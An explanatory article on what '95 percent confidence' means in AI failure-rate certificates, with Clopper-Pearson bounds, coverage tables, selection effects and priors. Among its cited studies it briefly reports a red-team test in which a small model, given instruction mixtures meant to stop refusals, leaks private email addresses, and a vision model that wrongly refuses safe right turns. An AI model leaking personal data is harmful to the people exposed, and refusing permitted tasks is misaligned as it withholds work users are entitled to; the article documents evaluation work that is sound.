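# What a 95 percent confidence level in AI failure-rate certificates does and does not mean

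## What does an AI failure-rate certificate state, and how is it computed?

An AI failure-rate certificate is a statistical statement about how often an AI system fails. Most certificates concern language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write replies to text prompts. A tester sends the model a random sample of prompts from a stated distribution, counts the unacceptable replies, and uses that count to compute an upper limit on the model's failure rate. The certificate might read, "With 95 percent confidence, the model fails on fewer than 1 percent of prompts from this distribution."

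C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published the method in 1934, and engineers use it to decide how many trials equipment must pass to be considered reliable. Collins (2010) sets out the formulas in *Binomial Distribution* for statisticians at the US Army Research Laboratory whose clients ask that question.

Testers sample a model's replies because they cannot check them all. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of possible replies to even a single prompt is the size of the model's vocabulary raised to the power of the reply's length. Testers also cannot prove that failures never happen. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods that verify a neural network from the inside do not scale to models this large, and that some failures are inevitable in so vast a space of inputs.

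### The parts of a certificate

A certificate starts from a fixed model with fixed settings. The settings include the model's standing instructions and its rule for picking each next word, because changing either can change how often the model fails.

The next component is the prompt distribution, a rule for drawing prompts at random. Chaudhary and colleagues built Lumos, a programming language for writing such rules. One of their programs tests whether a model stays safe through a three-turn conversation. It picks a harmful question at random from a network of related questions, moves to a random neighbour for the second turn, and moves again for the third. Each run produces one test item.

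A judge then marks each reply pass or fail. The judge may be a human, a keyword search, or another language model. The result depends on the judge's standard as well as the model. Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a stricter judge, one that flags borderline replies, raises the measured rate of harm even when the model hasn't changed.

Given these three, the failure rate p is the probability that the model fails on a prompt drawn at random from the stated distribution, as scored by the stated judge. The value of p is fixed but unknown. The tester draws n prompts independently, counts k failures, and reports an upper confidence bound on p with a confidence level, here 95 percent.

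*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) contains all of these parts. It describes a system that translates plain English into SysML v2, a formal language for engineering designs. The system produced output that an automatic checker accepted in all 604 test cases, and the certificate puts its failure rate below about 0.5 percent with 95 percent confidence. The certificate covers only prompts like those in one benchmark, under one checker and one controlling program. The "model" is a mixture of four language models, and the bound applies to a case drawn from that mixture, so any one of the four could fail more often than 0.5 percent.

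### From a count of failures to a bound

If each prompt has the same probability p of producing a failure, and no draw affects another, the number of failures X follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly j failures in n prompts is

$$P(X=j)=\binom{n}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}.$$

Adding these terms from j = 0 to j = k gives the probability of k or fewer failures. This probability falls as p grows, because a model that fails more often is less likely to produce so few failures.

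The Clopper-Pearson bound turns this around. The tester has seen k failures and goes through the possible values of p one by one, asking of each how probable a result this good would be. Any value that makes k or fewer failures a 5 percent event, or rarer, goes out. The values that survive run from zero up to a cut-off, and the cut-off is the upper bound, the number $p_U$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j}=0.05.$$

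A tester who follows this rule gets a bound at or above the true failure rate in at least 95 percent of repetitions, a property statisticians call coverage. The bound is the 95th percentile of the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which a spreadsheet can compute.

When the model never fails, only the first term of the sum is left. The equation becomes $(1-p_U)^n=0.05$, and so

$$p_U=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

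For large n, the bound is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. For example, 1,500 prompts without a failure give a bound of about 0.2 percent.

### 299 prompts and no failures

Suppose a tester wants to certify that a model fails on fewer than 1 percent of prompts. The tester draws 299 prompts, and the model passes them all. The formula gives a bound of 0.997 percent, just below the 1 percent target.

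A model that fails exactly 1 percent of the time passes any one prompt with probability 0.99, and passes 299 in a row with probability 0.99^299, or 4.95 percent. A model with a higher failure rate is even less likely to pass them all. With 298 prompts the probability would be 5.004 percent, just above the 5 percent limit, so 299 is the minimum. The rule of three is not accurate enough here, because it gives 3/299, or 1.003 percent, which would miss the 1 percent target.

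With fewer than 299 prompts, the tester cannot certify a failure rate "below 1 percent", even if the model never fails. In Collins's tables, 100 trials with no failures give an upper bound of 2.95 percent, and 500 give 0.60 percent. Cutting the target rate to a tenth requires about ten times as many prompts, so certifying "below 0.1 percent" takes 2,995.

One failure in 299 prompts raises the bound to 1.58 percent, so a tester who wants to allow for failures has to plan a longer test.

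| Failures in the test | Prompts needed to certify "below 1 percent" | Failure rate in the sample | Chance that a model failing exactly 1 percent of the time does this well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0 percent | 4.95 percent |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21 percent | 4.98 percent |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32 percent | 4.98 percent |
| 3 | 773 | 0.39 percent | just under 5 percent |

*Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) gives the same four sample sizes for nuclear engineering. The trials are runs of a reactor simulation, and the engineer wants a value that 99 percent of runs would stay under. A run above that value corresponds to a failed prompt, and the arithmetic is identical.

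The extra prompts make a good model more likely to pass, while the protection against a bad model stays the same. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the target, has a 74 percent chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure and about a 99 percent chance of failing no more than three times in 773 prompts.

Two rows of the table describe real tests from *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026). Lee tested whether a small language model, with an added component trained to read its internal activity, could follow long streams of events. The model passed all 299 streams, which put its pass rate above 99 percent with 95 percent confidence. On a fresh machine, it passed 298 of 299 new streams and missed that target. Lee then planned a separate test of 473 new streams, a size that allows one failure, and the model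 passed 472. Each stream held 43,687 events, and one misread event failed the whole stream, so the 1 percent is a share of streams and gives little direct information about the error rate for single events.

### Two percentages, two subjects

In the statement "with 95 percent confidence, below 1 percent", the 1 percent is an upper limit on the share of prompts on which the model fails. The 95 percent is the share of repetitions of the procedure in which a bound computed this way is true. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), which certifies automatic controllers that vendors supply as sealed software, distinguishes the two by purpose. The acceptable failure rate expresses how much risk the buyer will tolerate in use, and the confidence level deals with the uncertainty that comes from testing only a finite sample.

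A tester can certify a lower maximum failure rate by accepting a lower confidence level, without sending another prompt. The same 299 clean replies from the same model support an upper bound of 0.77 percent at 90 percent confidence, 0.997 percent at 95 percent, and 1.53 percent at 99 percent.

Swapping the reliability and confidence levels can greatly change the number of trials needed. Showing with 95 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of cases are fine takes 299 trials with no failures, while showing with 99 percent confidence that at least 95 percent are fine takes 90. Even specialists sometimes swap the two. In the summary of his report, Collins tells an imagined client that 29 trials with no failures establish 95 percent reliability with 90 percent confidence. He later calculates that 29 trials establish 90 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence. The levels the client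 asked for require 45 trials.

### Bounds that reassure and bounds that alarm

The bound in the running example is one-sided. It limits the failure rate only from above, so the whole 5 percent chance of error is on that side. A two-sided interval has both a lower and an upper limit, and the usual Clopper-Pearson version allows a 2.5 percent chance of error for each. The equations in Nazeri and colleagues have this form. For 299 prompts with no failures, the two-sided upper limit is 1.23 percent, and bringing it below 1 percent would take 368 prompts with no failures. Readers comparing two "95 percent" certificates therefore need to know whether each is one-sided or two-sided.

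An upper bound on the failure rate is meant to reassure, while a lower bound is meant to show that the model fails at least a certain fraction of the time. To compute a lower bound, the tester reverses the upper-bound calculation and rules out every value of p so low that the probability of k or more failures would be 5 percent or less. A test with no failures gives a lower bound of zero. One failure in 299 prompts gives a lower bound of 0.017 percent, which shows little more than that failures occur.

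In a starker case, Chaudhary and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, 200 simulated road scenes in heavy rain and asked whether a right turn was possible. It was possible in every scene, but the model answered correctly 6 percent of the time. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for correct answers runs from 3 to 10 percent, so the failure rate is at least 90 percent. The meaning of that rate depends on what the judge counts as a failure. Here, a failure was refusing a turn on a clear road, which is excessive caution more than recklessness.

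Their best-known result is also a lower bound. They report with 95 percent confidence that Qwen-3 (4B), a small language model, reveals private email information with probability at least 24 percent under adversarial prompts. They took ten passages from the email archive of the energy company Enron and asked the model to continue each with a person's address. They tested each passage with 50 random mixtures of instructions meant to stop the model from refusing, placing each mixture before the passage.

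Chaudhary and colleagues calculated the 24 percent from probabilities rather than by counting failures. For each prompt, a program called BEAVER computed limits on the probability that the model would keep the address private, taking into account every reply the model could generate. These limits are fractions, and Clopper-Pearson works only with passes and fails, so they combined them with another formula, the empirical Bernstein bound, which takes the average and adds a margin for sampling error. For seven of the ten passages, the upper limit on that probability was 100 percent, which is no evidence of leaking. For the other three it was 21 percent, so the model leaks the address at least 79 percent of the time. The ten upper limits average 76 percent, and subtracting that from 100 percent gives the headline figure of 24 percent.

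The figure therefore averages three passages that the model leaks most of the time with seven where the test could not show that it leaks. The 95 percent confidence level does not automatically apply to this average, because each of the ten ceilings has up to a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong. Adding up those chances guarantees only 75 percent confidence that all ten hold. The adversarial instructions do not change the figure, since the ceilings for Qwen-3 are the same without them.

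The settings matter even more. When Chaudhary and colleagues took one ordinary reply per prompt and applied Clopper-Pearson, the same model leaked the address between 1 and 6 percent of the time. They attribute the gap to the default way of choosing words, which produces only some of the replies that BEAVER considers. The lower figures are the relevant ones for someone asking how often the model leaks in ordinary use.

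### What has to be settled before the first prompt

The formula uses only n, k and the 5 percent, so it doesn't account for how the test came about. But the 95 percent confidence level is valid only if the tester settled four things in advance.

- The number of prompts. The tester chose 299, or 473 with one failure allowed, before seeing any replies.
- The distribution. Every prompt comes from the same rule, whatever the model said to the earlier ones, and no draw influences another. Lee fixed the random seeds before each run and carried no stored computation over from one stream to the next. GS and colleagues reset their simulator before every trial for the same reason.
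- The judge. Its standard stays the same from the first reply to the last. Chaudhary and colleagues add that a language model acting as judge must start a fresh session for each reply, so that one verdict cannot colour the next.
- The run. The tester committed to reporting this run, whatever it showed.

If any of these was undecided when the replies started to come in, the tester can still compute 0.997 percent from the 299 clean replies, but the true confidence may be well below 95 percent.

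## What is the 95 percent a probability of?

The 95 percent describes the testing procedure. Suppose a tester repeated the 299-prompt test thousands of times on the same model, with fresh prompts each time. The model's true failure rate would stay the same, but the number of failures would vary, and so would the bound calculated from it. In the long run, the bound would be below the true failure rate in at most 5 percent of repetitions.

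Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, described their limits as giving a correct prediction in a specified percentage of repeated samples. In 1937 the statistician Jerzy Neyman turned the idea into a general theory. As Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016) summarise it in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, the researcher collects data, computes limits by a chosen rule, and states that the unknown quantity lies within them. The rule must make that statement true in the specified percentage of cases.

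The rule must also do this whatever the value of the unknown quantity. Agresti and Min (2001), in *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions*, give this as the traditional definition of a confidence interval. A tester needs this condition because they don't know the failure rate. A rule that worked for models failing 0.1 percent of the time, but not for those failing 3 percent, would not protect against the worse models.

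### Why the bound is true at least 95 percent of the time

This short proof of the Clopper-Pearson bound follows Scholz (2007), *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*.

The tester rules out a failure rate if, at that rate, the probability of seeing as few failures as the test produced would be 5 percent or less. The bound is the lowest rate that the tester rules out. So whatever the true failure rate is, the statement "the failure rate is below the bound" is false exactly when the tester has ruled out that rate.

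Now let c be the largest number of failures for which $P_p(X\le c)\le 0.05$. The tester rules out p after c failures or fewer, and keeps it after more than c. So

$$P_p(\text{the bound is false})=P_p(X\le c)\le 0.05.$$

If the probability of zero failures is above 5 percent, no such c exists and the bound is never false. The argument works for any p, so the tester doesn't need to know its true value.

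The proof assumes that the number of failures follows a binomial distribution. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) points out that the binomial is unusual because a statistician can often be sure that it describes the data exactly, not just approximately. In a certificate, the assumption is justified because the draws are independent and come from one fixed distribution.

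### Coverage with 299 prompts

The proof gives a minimum coverage, but the actual coverage depends on the model's true failure rate. For any true rate, the coverage is 100 percent minus the total probability of the results whose bounds fall below that rate. With 299 prompts, the bounds for zero, one, two and three failures are 0.997, 1.58, 2.09 and 2.57 percent.

| True failure rate | Results that give a false bound | Coverage |
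|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | none | 100 percent |
| 0.99 percent | none | 100 percent |
| 1 percent | 0 failures | 95.05 percent |
| 1.5 percent | 0 failures | 98.9 percent |
| 1.6 percent | 0 or 1 failure | 95.3 percent |
| 2 percent | 0 or 1 failure | 98.3 percent |
| 3 percent | 0 to 3 failures | 98.0 percent |
| 5 percent | 0 to 8 failures | 96.5 percent |

For any failure rate below 0.997 percent, coverage is 100 percent, because no result can give a bound lower than 0.997 percent. At a failure rate of 1 percent, only a run without failures gives a false bound, so coverage is 95.05 percent. At 2 percent, a run with exactly one failure also gives a false bound, but coverage rises to 98.3 percent because the chance of no failures is only 0.24 percent and the chance of exactly one is 1.45 percent.

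A graph of coverage against the true rate has a sawtooth shape. As the true rate rises from one possible bound towards the next, the same few results remain misleading but become less likely, so coverage climbs. When the rate passes the next possible bound, one more result becomes misleading and coverage drops back to just above 95 percent. Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly plot this pattern for samples of 20 in *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* and note that Clopper-Pearson coverage exceeds the promised level at almost every rate.

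The probability that the test procedure gives a correct bound is thus at least 95 percent, whatever the model's true failure rate. In the running example, one of the low points of that probability is at a true failure rate almost exactly equal to the 1 percent target. A model that fails 2 percent of the time would earn a "below 1 percent" certificate in only about one run in 420.

### A floor or an average?

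Some statisticians think it is too strict to require at least 95 percent coverage at every failure rate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and prefer methods whose coverage stays close to 95 percent, even if it sometimes falls below. Because the number of failures is always a whole number, no method can have exactly 95 percent coverage at every failure rate unless it uses an extra random draw to help set the bound.

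Coverage dips further with some methods than with others. The textbook formula, which takes the observed rate and adds a multiple of its estimated standard error, does badly when failures are rare. Brown and colleagues calculate that for a true rate of 0.5 percent, the two-sided 95 percent version has 94.5 percent coverage with 591 trials and 79.2 percent with 592. The formula is also useless when a test produces no failures, because the estimated standard error is then zero and so is the upper bound.

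Wilson's method, one of those that Brown and colleagues recommend, is a stronger alternative. Its one-sided version needs only 268 replies without a failure to give a bound below 1 percent, which is 31 fewer. But a model that fails exactly 1 percent of the time has a 6.8 percent chance of producing no failures in 268 prompts.

In comments printed with Brown and colleagues' paper, other statisticians defended the requirement that coverage never fall below 95 percent. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta objected to the view that too much coverage is as bad as too little. Garthwaite and colleagues propose a compromise that lets coverage fall below 95 percent at single points but requires it to average at least 95 percent across each tooth of the sawtooth-shaped coverage curve.

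For a safety certificate, guaranteeing at least 95 percent coverage at every failure rate seems better than averaging 95 percent over a range of rates. An average doesn't protect a buyer whose model has a failure rate where coverage is below 95 percent, and the buyer can't tell whether it does. Some regulators require exact methods for this reason, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*. Scholz, who writes about accidents and defects, also chooses the guaranteed minimum and treats any extra coverage as a bonus.

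### Before the test and after it

Before the tester draws any prompts, the probability is at least 95 percent that the bound will be at or above the failure rate. The bound is still random at that stage because it depends on which prompts the tester draws.

Once the model has passed all 299 prompts, the bound is fixed at 0.997 percent. The statement "the failure rate is below 0.997 percent" then compares two fixed numbers, one of them unknown. It is either true or false, and nothing random remains for the 95 percent to describe. Neyman asked whether the probability still applied once the sample was drawn. His answer, which Morey and colleagues quote, was "obviously in the negative".

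Suppose we repeat the test in the running example many times with the same model and keep only the runs with no failures. The bound of 0.997 percent is true in all of these runs if the model's true failure rate is 0.9 percent, and false in all of them if the true rate is 1.1 percent. No failure rate would make the bound true in 95 percent of them.

Ordinary wording makes the difference easy to miss. Chaudhary and colleagues write that the interval from $p_{low}$ to $p_{high}$ "contains the true probability p with probability 1−δ", where δ is the permitted chance of error. This is correct if the two limits stand for whatever numbers a future test will produce. But the sentence follows a description of the tester counting the successes and computing the limits, so a reader can easily substitute numbers that have already been computed. For the right turns in heavy rain, that would give "the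 interval from 3 to 10 percent contains the true probability with probability 95 percent", which the method does not support.

The same symbols are used for both stages, so they don't show which one is meant. Morey and colleagues avoid this problem by using two terms. A "confidence procedure" is the random process that generates intervals, and a "confidence interval" is one fixed result. In those terms, the 95 percent applies to the procedure.

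### The lost submarine

A buyer who knew only that a procedure is right 95 percent of the time could reasonably be 95 percent sure of a particular result. But the buyer usually knows the data too, and the data can change how sure they should be. Morey and colleagues show how large this change can be with an example that earlier statisticians had used in other forms.

Suppose a 10-metre submersible has lost contact with its support ship, and rescuers must locate its hatch, which is exactly halfway along the hull. Two bubbles rise to the surface, each from a random point along the hull. One statistician suggests using the interval between the two bubbles. It contains the hatch whenever the bubbles come from opposite sides of it, which happens half the time, so this is a valid 50 percent confidence interval.

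Suppose the bubbles come up 9 metres apart. No bubble can rise more than 5 metres from the hatch, so the hatch must lie between them, and the rescuers' 50 percent interval is certain to contain it.

If the bubbles are half a metre apart, they could have come from almost anywhere on the hull. The rear bubble can lie anywhere along a 9.5-metre stretch, and the hatch falls between the two bubbles only if the rear one lies in one particular half-metre of that stretch. The interval therefore contains the hatch in about 5 percent of such cases.

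The same thing can happen at 95 percent. With six bubbles, the interval between the outermost two misses the hatch only if all six rise from the same side of it. This has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1 percent, so coverage is 96.9 percent. If the six bubbles span more than 5 metres, the interval is certain to contain the hatch. If they span exactly half a metre, it has the same 5 percent chance of containing the hatch as before. Such a tight cluster is very rare, so it barely affects the average.

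The example proves that a procedure's coverage doesn't automatically apply to a particular result. Coverage is an average over every result the procedure might give, and the data may show that a particular result belongs to a group whose intervals contain the true value far more or less often than average. The example doesn't prove that every confidence interval has this flaw, because the interval between the bubbles is unusual in being shortest when the rescuers know least.

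### Can a failure count give the same warning?

Clopper-Pearson bounds behave much better. If all 299 prompts fail, the upper bound is 100 percent, which must be true. But there is no set of results for which the bound is usually wrong whatever the model's failure rate, because every possible bound is true for a model that fails less than 0.997 percent of the time. The order of the passes and failures gives no further information about the failure rate, because every order is equally likely once the count is known.

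A tester can learn more from the prompts themselves. Suppose one prompt in a hundred from the stated distribution is in Welsh, and a model fails on all the Welsh prompts and no others. Its failure rate is 1 percent. It passes the test only if none of the 299 sampled prompts is in Welsh, which has a probability of 4.95 percent, and the resulting bound is then false. The 95 percent confidence level already allows for such samples. But a tester who looks through the prompts and finds no Welsh knows that this sample holds no direct evidence about Welsh, and the bound doesn't reflect that.

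### The case for coverage

Morey and colleagues conclude that researchers should replace confidence intervals with Bayesian methods, which start from a prior, a judgement of how probable each failure rate was before the test. They think a guarantee about repetitions is of little use to a scientist who wants to know what to believe about one quantity.

The guarantee is better suited to certification. The tester doesn't need a prior, so a developer and a sceptical buyer can check the same calculation without first agreeing on how good the model is likely to be. The guarantee also holds for every failure rate. A developer who submits a model that fails 1 percent of the time or more has at most a 4.95 percent chance of getting a "below 1 percent" certificate from any one run, however they chose the model and even if they know it is bad.

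The repetitions can also involve different models. An evaluator might test a thousand models over several years, with a different prompt distribution and judge for each. If every run is independent and follows the rules, the evaluator should expect no more than about 50 false bounds. That 5 percent is a share of all the runs, including those in which the model failed too often to earn a certificate, so among the models that passed, more than 5 percent of the bounds could be false.

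This is close to what Neyman meant. Morey and colleagues quote a later paper in which he said that the user of an interval decides "to behave as if" the true value lay inside it, and that this decision does not involve belief. An evaluator who acts this way will sometimes approve a bad model without knowing which one. The rule limits how often that happens, provided the evaluator settles the procedure in advance and reports every run.

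## Why is it not a 95 percent probability that this model is safe?

Buyers see only the certificates an evaluator issued, and the share of those that are false depends on how many bad models the evaluator tested.

### One hundred candidate models

Suppose developers submit 100 models for a "below 1 percent" certificate. Ninety are bad and fail on 1.1 percent of prompts, just above the target. The other ten are good and fail on 0.1 percent. The evaluator doesn't know which are which, so they run the 299-prompt test on each model and certify only those with no failures.

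A bad model passes with probability 0.989^299, or 3.66 percent, so about 3.3 of the 90 bad models get a certificate. A good model passes with probability 0.999^299, or 74.1 percent, so about 7.4 of the ten good models get one. The evaluator therefore issues 10.7 certificates on average, and 3.3 of them, or 31 percent, are false.

These tests were all valid, with coverage of 96.3 percent for each bad model and 100 percent for each good one. But a buyer who picks a certified model at random has a 69 percent chance of getting one that meets the target.

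The result changes with the mixture of models, even though the test stays the same.

| Bad models among the 100 | Good models certified | Bad models certified | Share of certificates that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37.1 | 1.8 | 5 percent |
| 90 | 7.4 | 3.3 | 31 percent |
| 99 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 83 percent |
| 100 | 0 | 3.7 | 100 percent |

When half the models are bad, about 95 percent of the certificates are true, so the common misreading happens to give the right answer. When all 100 are bad, the evaluator still issues three or four certificates on average, all of them false.

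The false certificates in this example are only slightly wrong, and a buyer may not mind much if a model fails on 1.1 percent of prompts instead of 1 percent. If the 90 bad models each failed on 2 percent of prompts, only 0.2 of them would pass on average, and about 3 percent of the certificates would be false. A model that fails on 5 percent of prompts has roughly a one in 4.6 million chance of passing, so a certificate is strong evidence against a failure rate that high, unless nearly every candidate is that bad.

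The test is much worse at telling models apart when their failure rates are close to the target. If the ten good models failed on 0.9 percent of prompts instead of 0.1 percent, each would have only a 6.7 percent chance of passing. With 90 other models failing on 1.1 percent of prompts, 83 percent of the certificates would be false.

### Bayes' rule for one model

Most buyers are interested in one model, and Bayes' rule gives the same calculation for that case. Suppose a buyer's model is a random pick from the original 100, so that before the test it has a 90 percent probability of being bad. After a pass, the probability is

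$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})\,P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})\,P(\text{bad})+P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})\,P(\text{good})}.$$

The vertical bar means "given". With the numbers filled in, this is

$$\frac{0.0366\times 0.9}{0.0366\times 0.9+0.741\times 0.1}=0.31.$$

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before the test, the odds were 9 to 1 that the model was bad. A good model has a 74.1 percent chance of passing and a bad one has a 3.66 percent chance, so a pass multiplies the odds that the model is good by about 20. That makes the odds about 9 to 4 that it is good.

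The test supplies only the factor of 20. The starting odds, called the prior, have to come from somewhere else. The statistician Arthur Bowley raised this problem when Neyman first presented his theory in 1934. In remarks that Morey and colleagues quote, Bowley wondered whether the confidence was a "confidence trick". Bowley said that an observer knows that either the true value is within the limits or something improbable has happened, and that weighing these two possibilities requires a judgement about how likely the value was beforehand.

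People who read the 95 percent as the probability that a model is safe are confusing two conditional probabilities. The test limits the probability that an unsafe model will pass, but these readers want the probability that a model is unsafe given that it passed. The two can be very different, just as almost every airline pilot can drive a car but very few drivers can fly an airliner.

In the running example, the 4.95 percent chance of passing comes from assuming that the model fails on exactly 1 percent of prompts. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, explain that a probability calculated from an assumption can't also be the probability that the assumption is true. Their list of 25 common misinterpretations includes the claim that a particular 95 percent interval has a 95 percent chance of containing the true value. They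 say an analyst needs a prior to make that kind of claim.

### Where the false bounds end up

Coverage includes every run, even those that end without a certificate. In the 100-model example, a bad model that fails once gets a bound of 1.58 percent, which is true, and so are the higher bounds for bad models that fail more often. The bounds for good models are always true. Only bad models with no failures get false bounds, and the 100 runs produce about 3.3 of these, fewer than the five that 95 percent coverage allows.

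All of those false bounds appear on certificates. Every bound is true in the 89 or so runs that end without a certificate, compared with 69 percent of the bounds in the 10.7 runs that end with one. The average over all 100 runs is 96.7 percent.

*Abraham Lincoln and confidence intervals* (2024), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, attributes the misreading to conditioning on the specific interval obtained, which leads to a stronger claim than the method supports.

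The same problem arises whenever analysts report only some of their intervals. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) studies a case close to the zero-failure certificate, in which the analyst computes intervals only for events that never occurred in the sample. Each experiment can then produce a true interval, a false interval or no interval. An ordinary 95 percent method limits how often a false interval appears across all experiments, but not the share of reported intervals that are false. *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (2017) reports that intervals for the most extreme estimates are usually wrong too often, while those for unremarkable estimates are right more often than the stated confidence level. In a certification test, zero failures is the most extreme favourable result.

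In 2005 Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proposed a measure of this error, the false coverage rate. It is the expected share of false intervals among those selected for reporting. If an evaluator reports R intervals and V of them are false, then, as *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) defines it,

$$\text{FCR}=E\!\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right].$$

E is the average over many repetitions. The maximum in the denominator makes a batch with no certificates count as having no errors. With 90 bad models, the false coverage rate is about 29 percent. This is slightly less than the 31 percent above because it averages the share in each batch instead of dividing one average by another. With 100 bad models, the rate is 97.6 percent because no model passes in 2.4 percent of batches.

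An evaluator can control this rate without a prior by using Benjamini and Yekutieli's method, which raises the confidence level for the selected intervals. The level rises further when a smaller share is selected. If 11 of 100 models pass, the evaluator multiplies the permitted 5 percent error by 11/100, which gives 0.55 percent. At the resulting 99.45 percent confidence level, 299 prompts without a failure support a bound of 1.73 percent. That bound is true for all the models in the example, but it is too high for a "below 1 percent" certificate.

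*Improving the false coverage rate adjusted confidence intervals* (Frostig and Benjamini, 2025) offers tighter intervals for estimates that must pass a threshold to be selected. The intervals tighten mostly at the end facing away from the threshold. A certificate's upper bound is the end facing the threshold, so it would gain little.

Both methods require the evaluator to know how many models took the test. A buyer with a single certificate usually doesn't know how many other models failed. Choosing among several runs of the same model is a different problem, because it can reduce the test's coverage below 95 percent.

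### When the misreading does little harm

For some priors, the probability that the model meets the target really is about 95 percent. Suppose that before the test a buyer considers every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent equally plausible. Statisticians call this a uniform prior, or a flat one. After 299 prompts without a failure, the posterior probability that the failure rate is below 1 percent is

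$$1-0.99^{300}=0.951.$$

The exponent is 300 because a uniform prior has the same effect here as one extra passed prompt. A buyer with this prior who misreads "95 percent confidence" as "95 percent probability" is off by a tenth of a percentage point.

With another prior, Beta(1,0), the agreement is exact. This prior gives each failure rate p a weight proportional to 1/(1 − p), and the Clopper-Pearson bound is the 95th percentile of the resulting beta posterior. A buyer who starts from this prior therefore assigns a probability of exactly 95 percent to the failure rate being below the bound, whatever the number of failures, as long as the model passes at least one prompt.

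Beta(1,0) is an odd description of anyone's beliefs because it concentrates on models that fail almost every time. The weight it gives to a failure rate grows without limit as the rate approaches 100 percent, so the total weight is infinite and the prior isn't a proper probability distribution. The test corrects this easily, because a single pass rules out a failure rate of 100 percent and 299 passes leave very little probability on any high rate.

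### What a flat prior assumes

The uniform prior is also hard to believe. It gives a new model a 50 percent chance of failing on more than half of all prompts and only a 1 percent chance of meeting the target. A developer who has been using the model for months knows 50 percent is far too high.

This mistake about very high failure rates hardly affects the answer, because the test rules them out anyway. If a buyer spreads all the probability evenly between 0 and 2 percent, the posterior probability of meeting the target is still 95.3 percent. The answer depends mainly on how the prior divides probability among rates close to the target.

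Suppose a developer adjusted a model until its in-house results were close to 1 percent, and then submitted it. A prior spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 percent would describe its failure rate better. Under that prior, the chance that the model meets the target is 50 percent before the test and 82 percent after it passes.

Whether a prior is flat also depends on the scale. Someone might consider it equally plausible that the failure rate lies between 0.01 and 0.1 percent, between 0.1 and 1 percent, between 1 and 10 percent, or between 10 and 100 percent. This prior is flat on a logarithmic scale and seems as neutral as the uniform one. With it, a model that passes the test has a 99.6 percent probability of meeting the target, so reading the confidence level as a 95 percent probability can also make a buyer too pessimistic.

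These buyers all saw the same 299 replies, but their answers range from 82 to 99.6 percent because their priors differ. None of these priors is right by default, and choosing one that a sceptic would accept requires evidence from outside the test.

A flat prior doesn't solve the selection problem either. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* gives an example where the 95 percent confidence intervals are identical to the 95 percent Bayesian intervals from a prior meant to express no information. If an analyst reports only some of the intervals, the Bayesian ones therefore miss the true value just as often. If the evaluator in the 100-model example used a uniform prior, each certified model would get a 95.1 percent probability of meeting the target, but 31 percent of the certificates would still be false. A prior that matched the actual mixture, with 90 percent probability on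 a failure rate of 1.1 percent, would give each certified model the correct probability of 69 percent.

Gelman considers flat priors a bigger problem than intervals themselves. In another blog post, *Problematic interpretations of confidence intervals*, he criticises using flat priors by default, especially in psychology, where effects are small and measurements noisy. The prior also has a large influence when a certificate is near its target, because the test can't easily distinguish between the possibilities that matter.

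### How people read confidence intervals

People have misread confidence intervals since Neyman introduced them. The Psychonomic Society's *Confidence intervals?* recounts a talk Neyman gave at the US Department of Agriculture in 1937. The economist Milton Friedman asked whether being correct in 95 percent of cases was the same as a 95 percent probability that the true value lay between the two computed limits, and Neyman told him it was not.

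Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, tested how common the mistake is among psychologists. They surveyed 442 first-year students who had not yet studied statistical inference, 34 master's students who had, and 120 researchers at three Dutch universities. They discarded two of the researchers' questionnaires for a missing or double answer. In the questionnaire, a fictional professor reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean. Respondents marked six statements true or false, after reading that all, several or none might be correct. "False" meant that the statement did not follow logically from the professor's result.

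Hoekstra and colleagues count all six statements as false. The table lists them in shortened form, with the percentage of each group that marked each one true.

| Statement | First-year students | Master's students | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability that the true mean is above 0 is at least 95 percent | 51 | 32 | 38 |
| The probability that the true mean is 0 is below 5 percent | 55 | 44 | 47 |
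| The hypothesis that the true mean is 0 is likely to be wrong | 73 | 68 | 86 |
| The true mean has a 95 percent probability of being between 0.1 and 0.4 | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| We can be 95 percent confident that the true mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 | 49 | 50 | 55 |
| In 95 percent of repeated experiments, the true mean falls between 0.1 and 0.4 | 66 | 79 | 58 |

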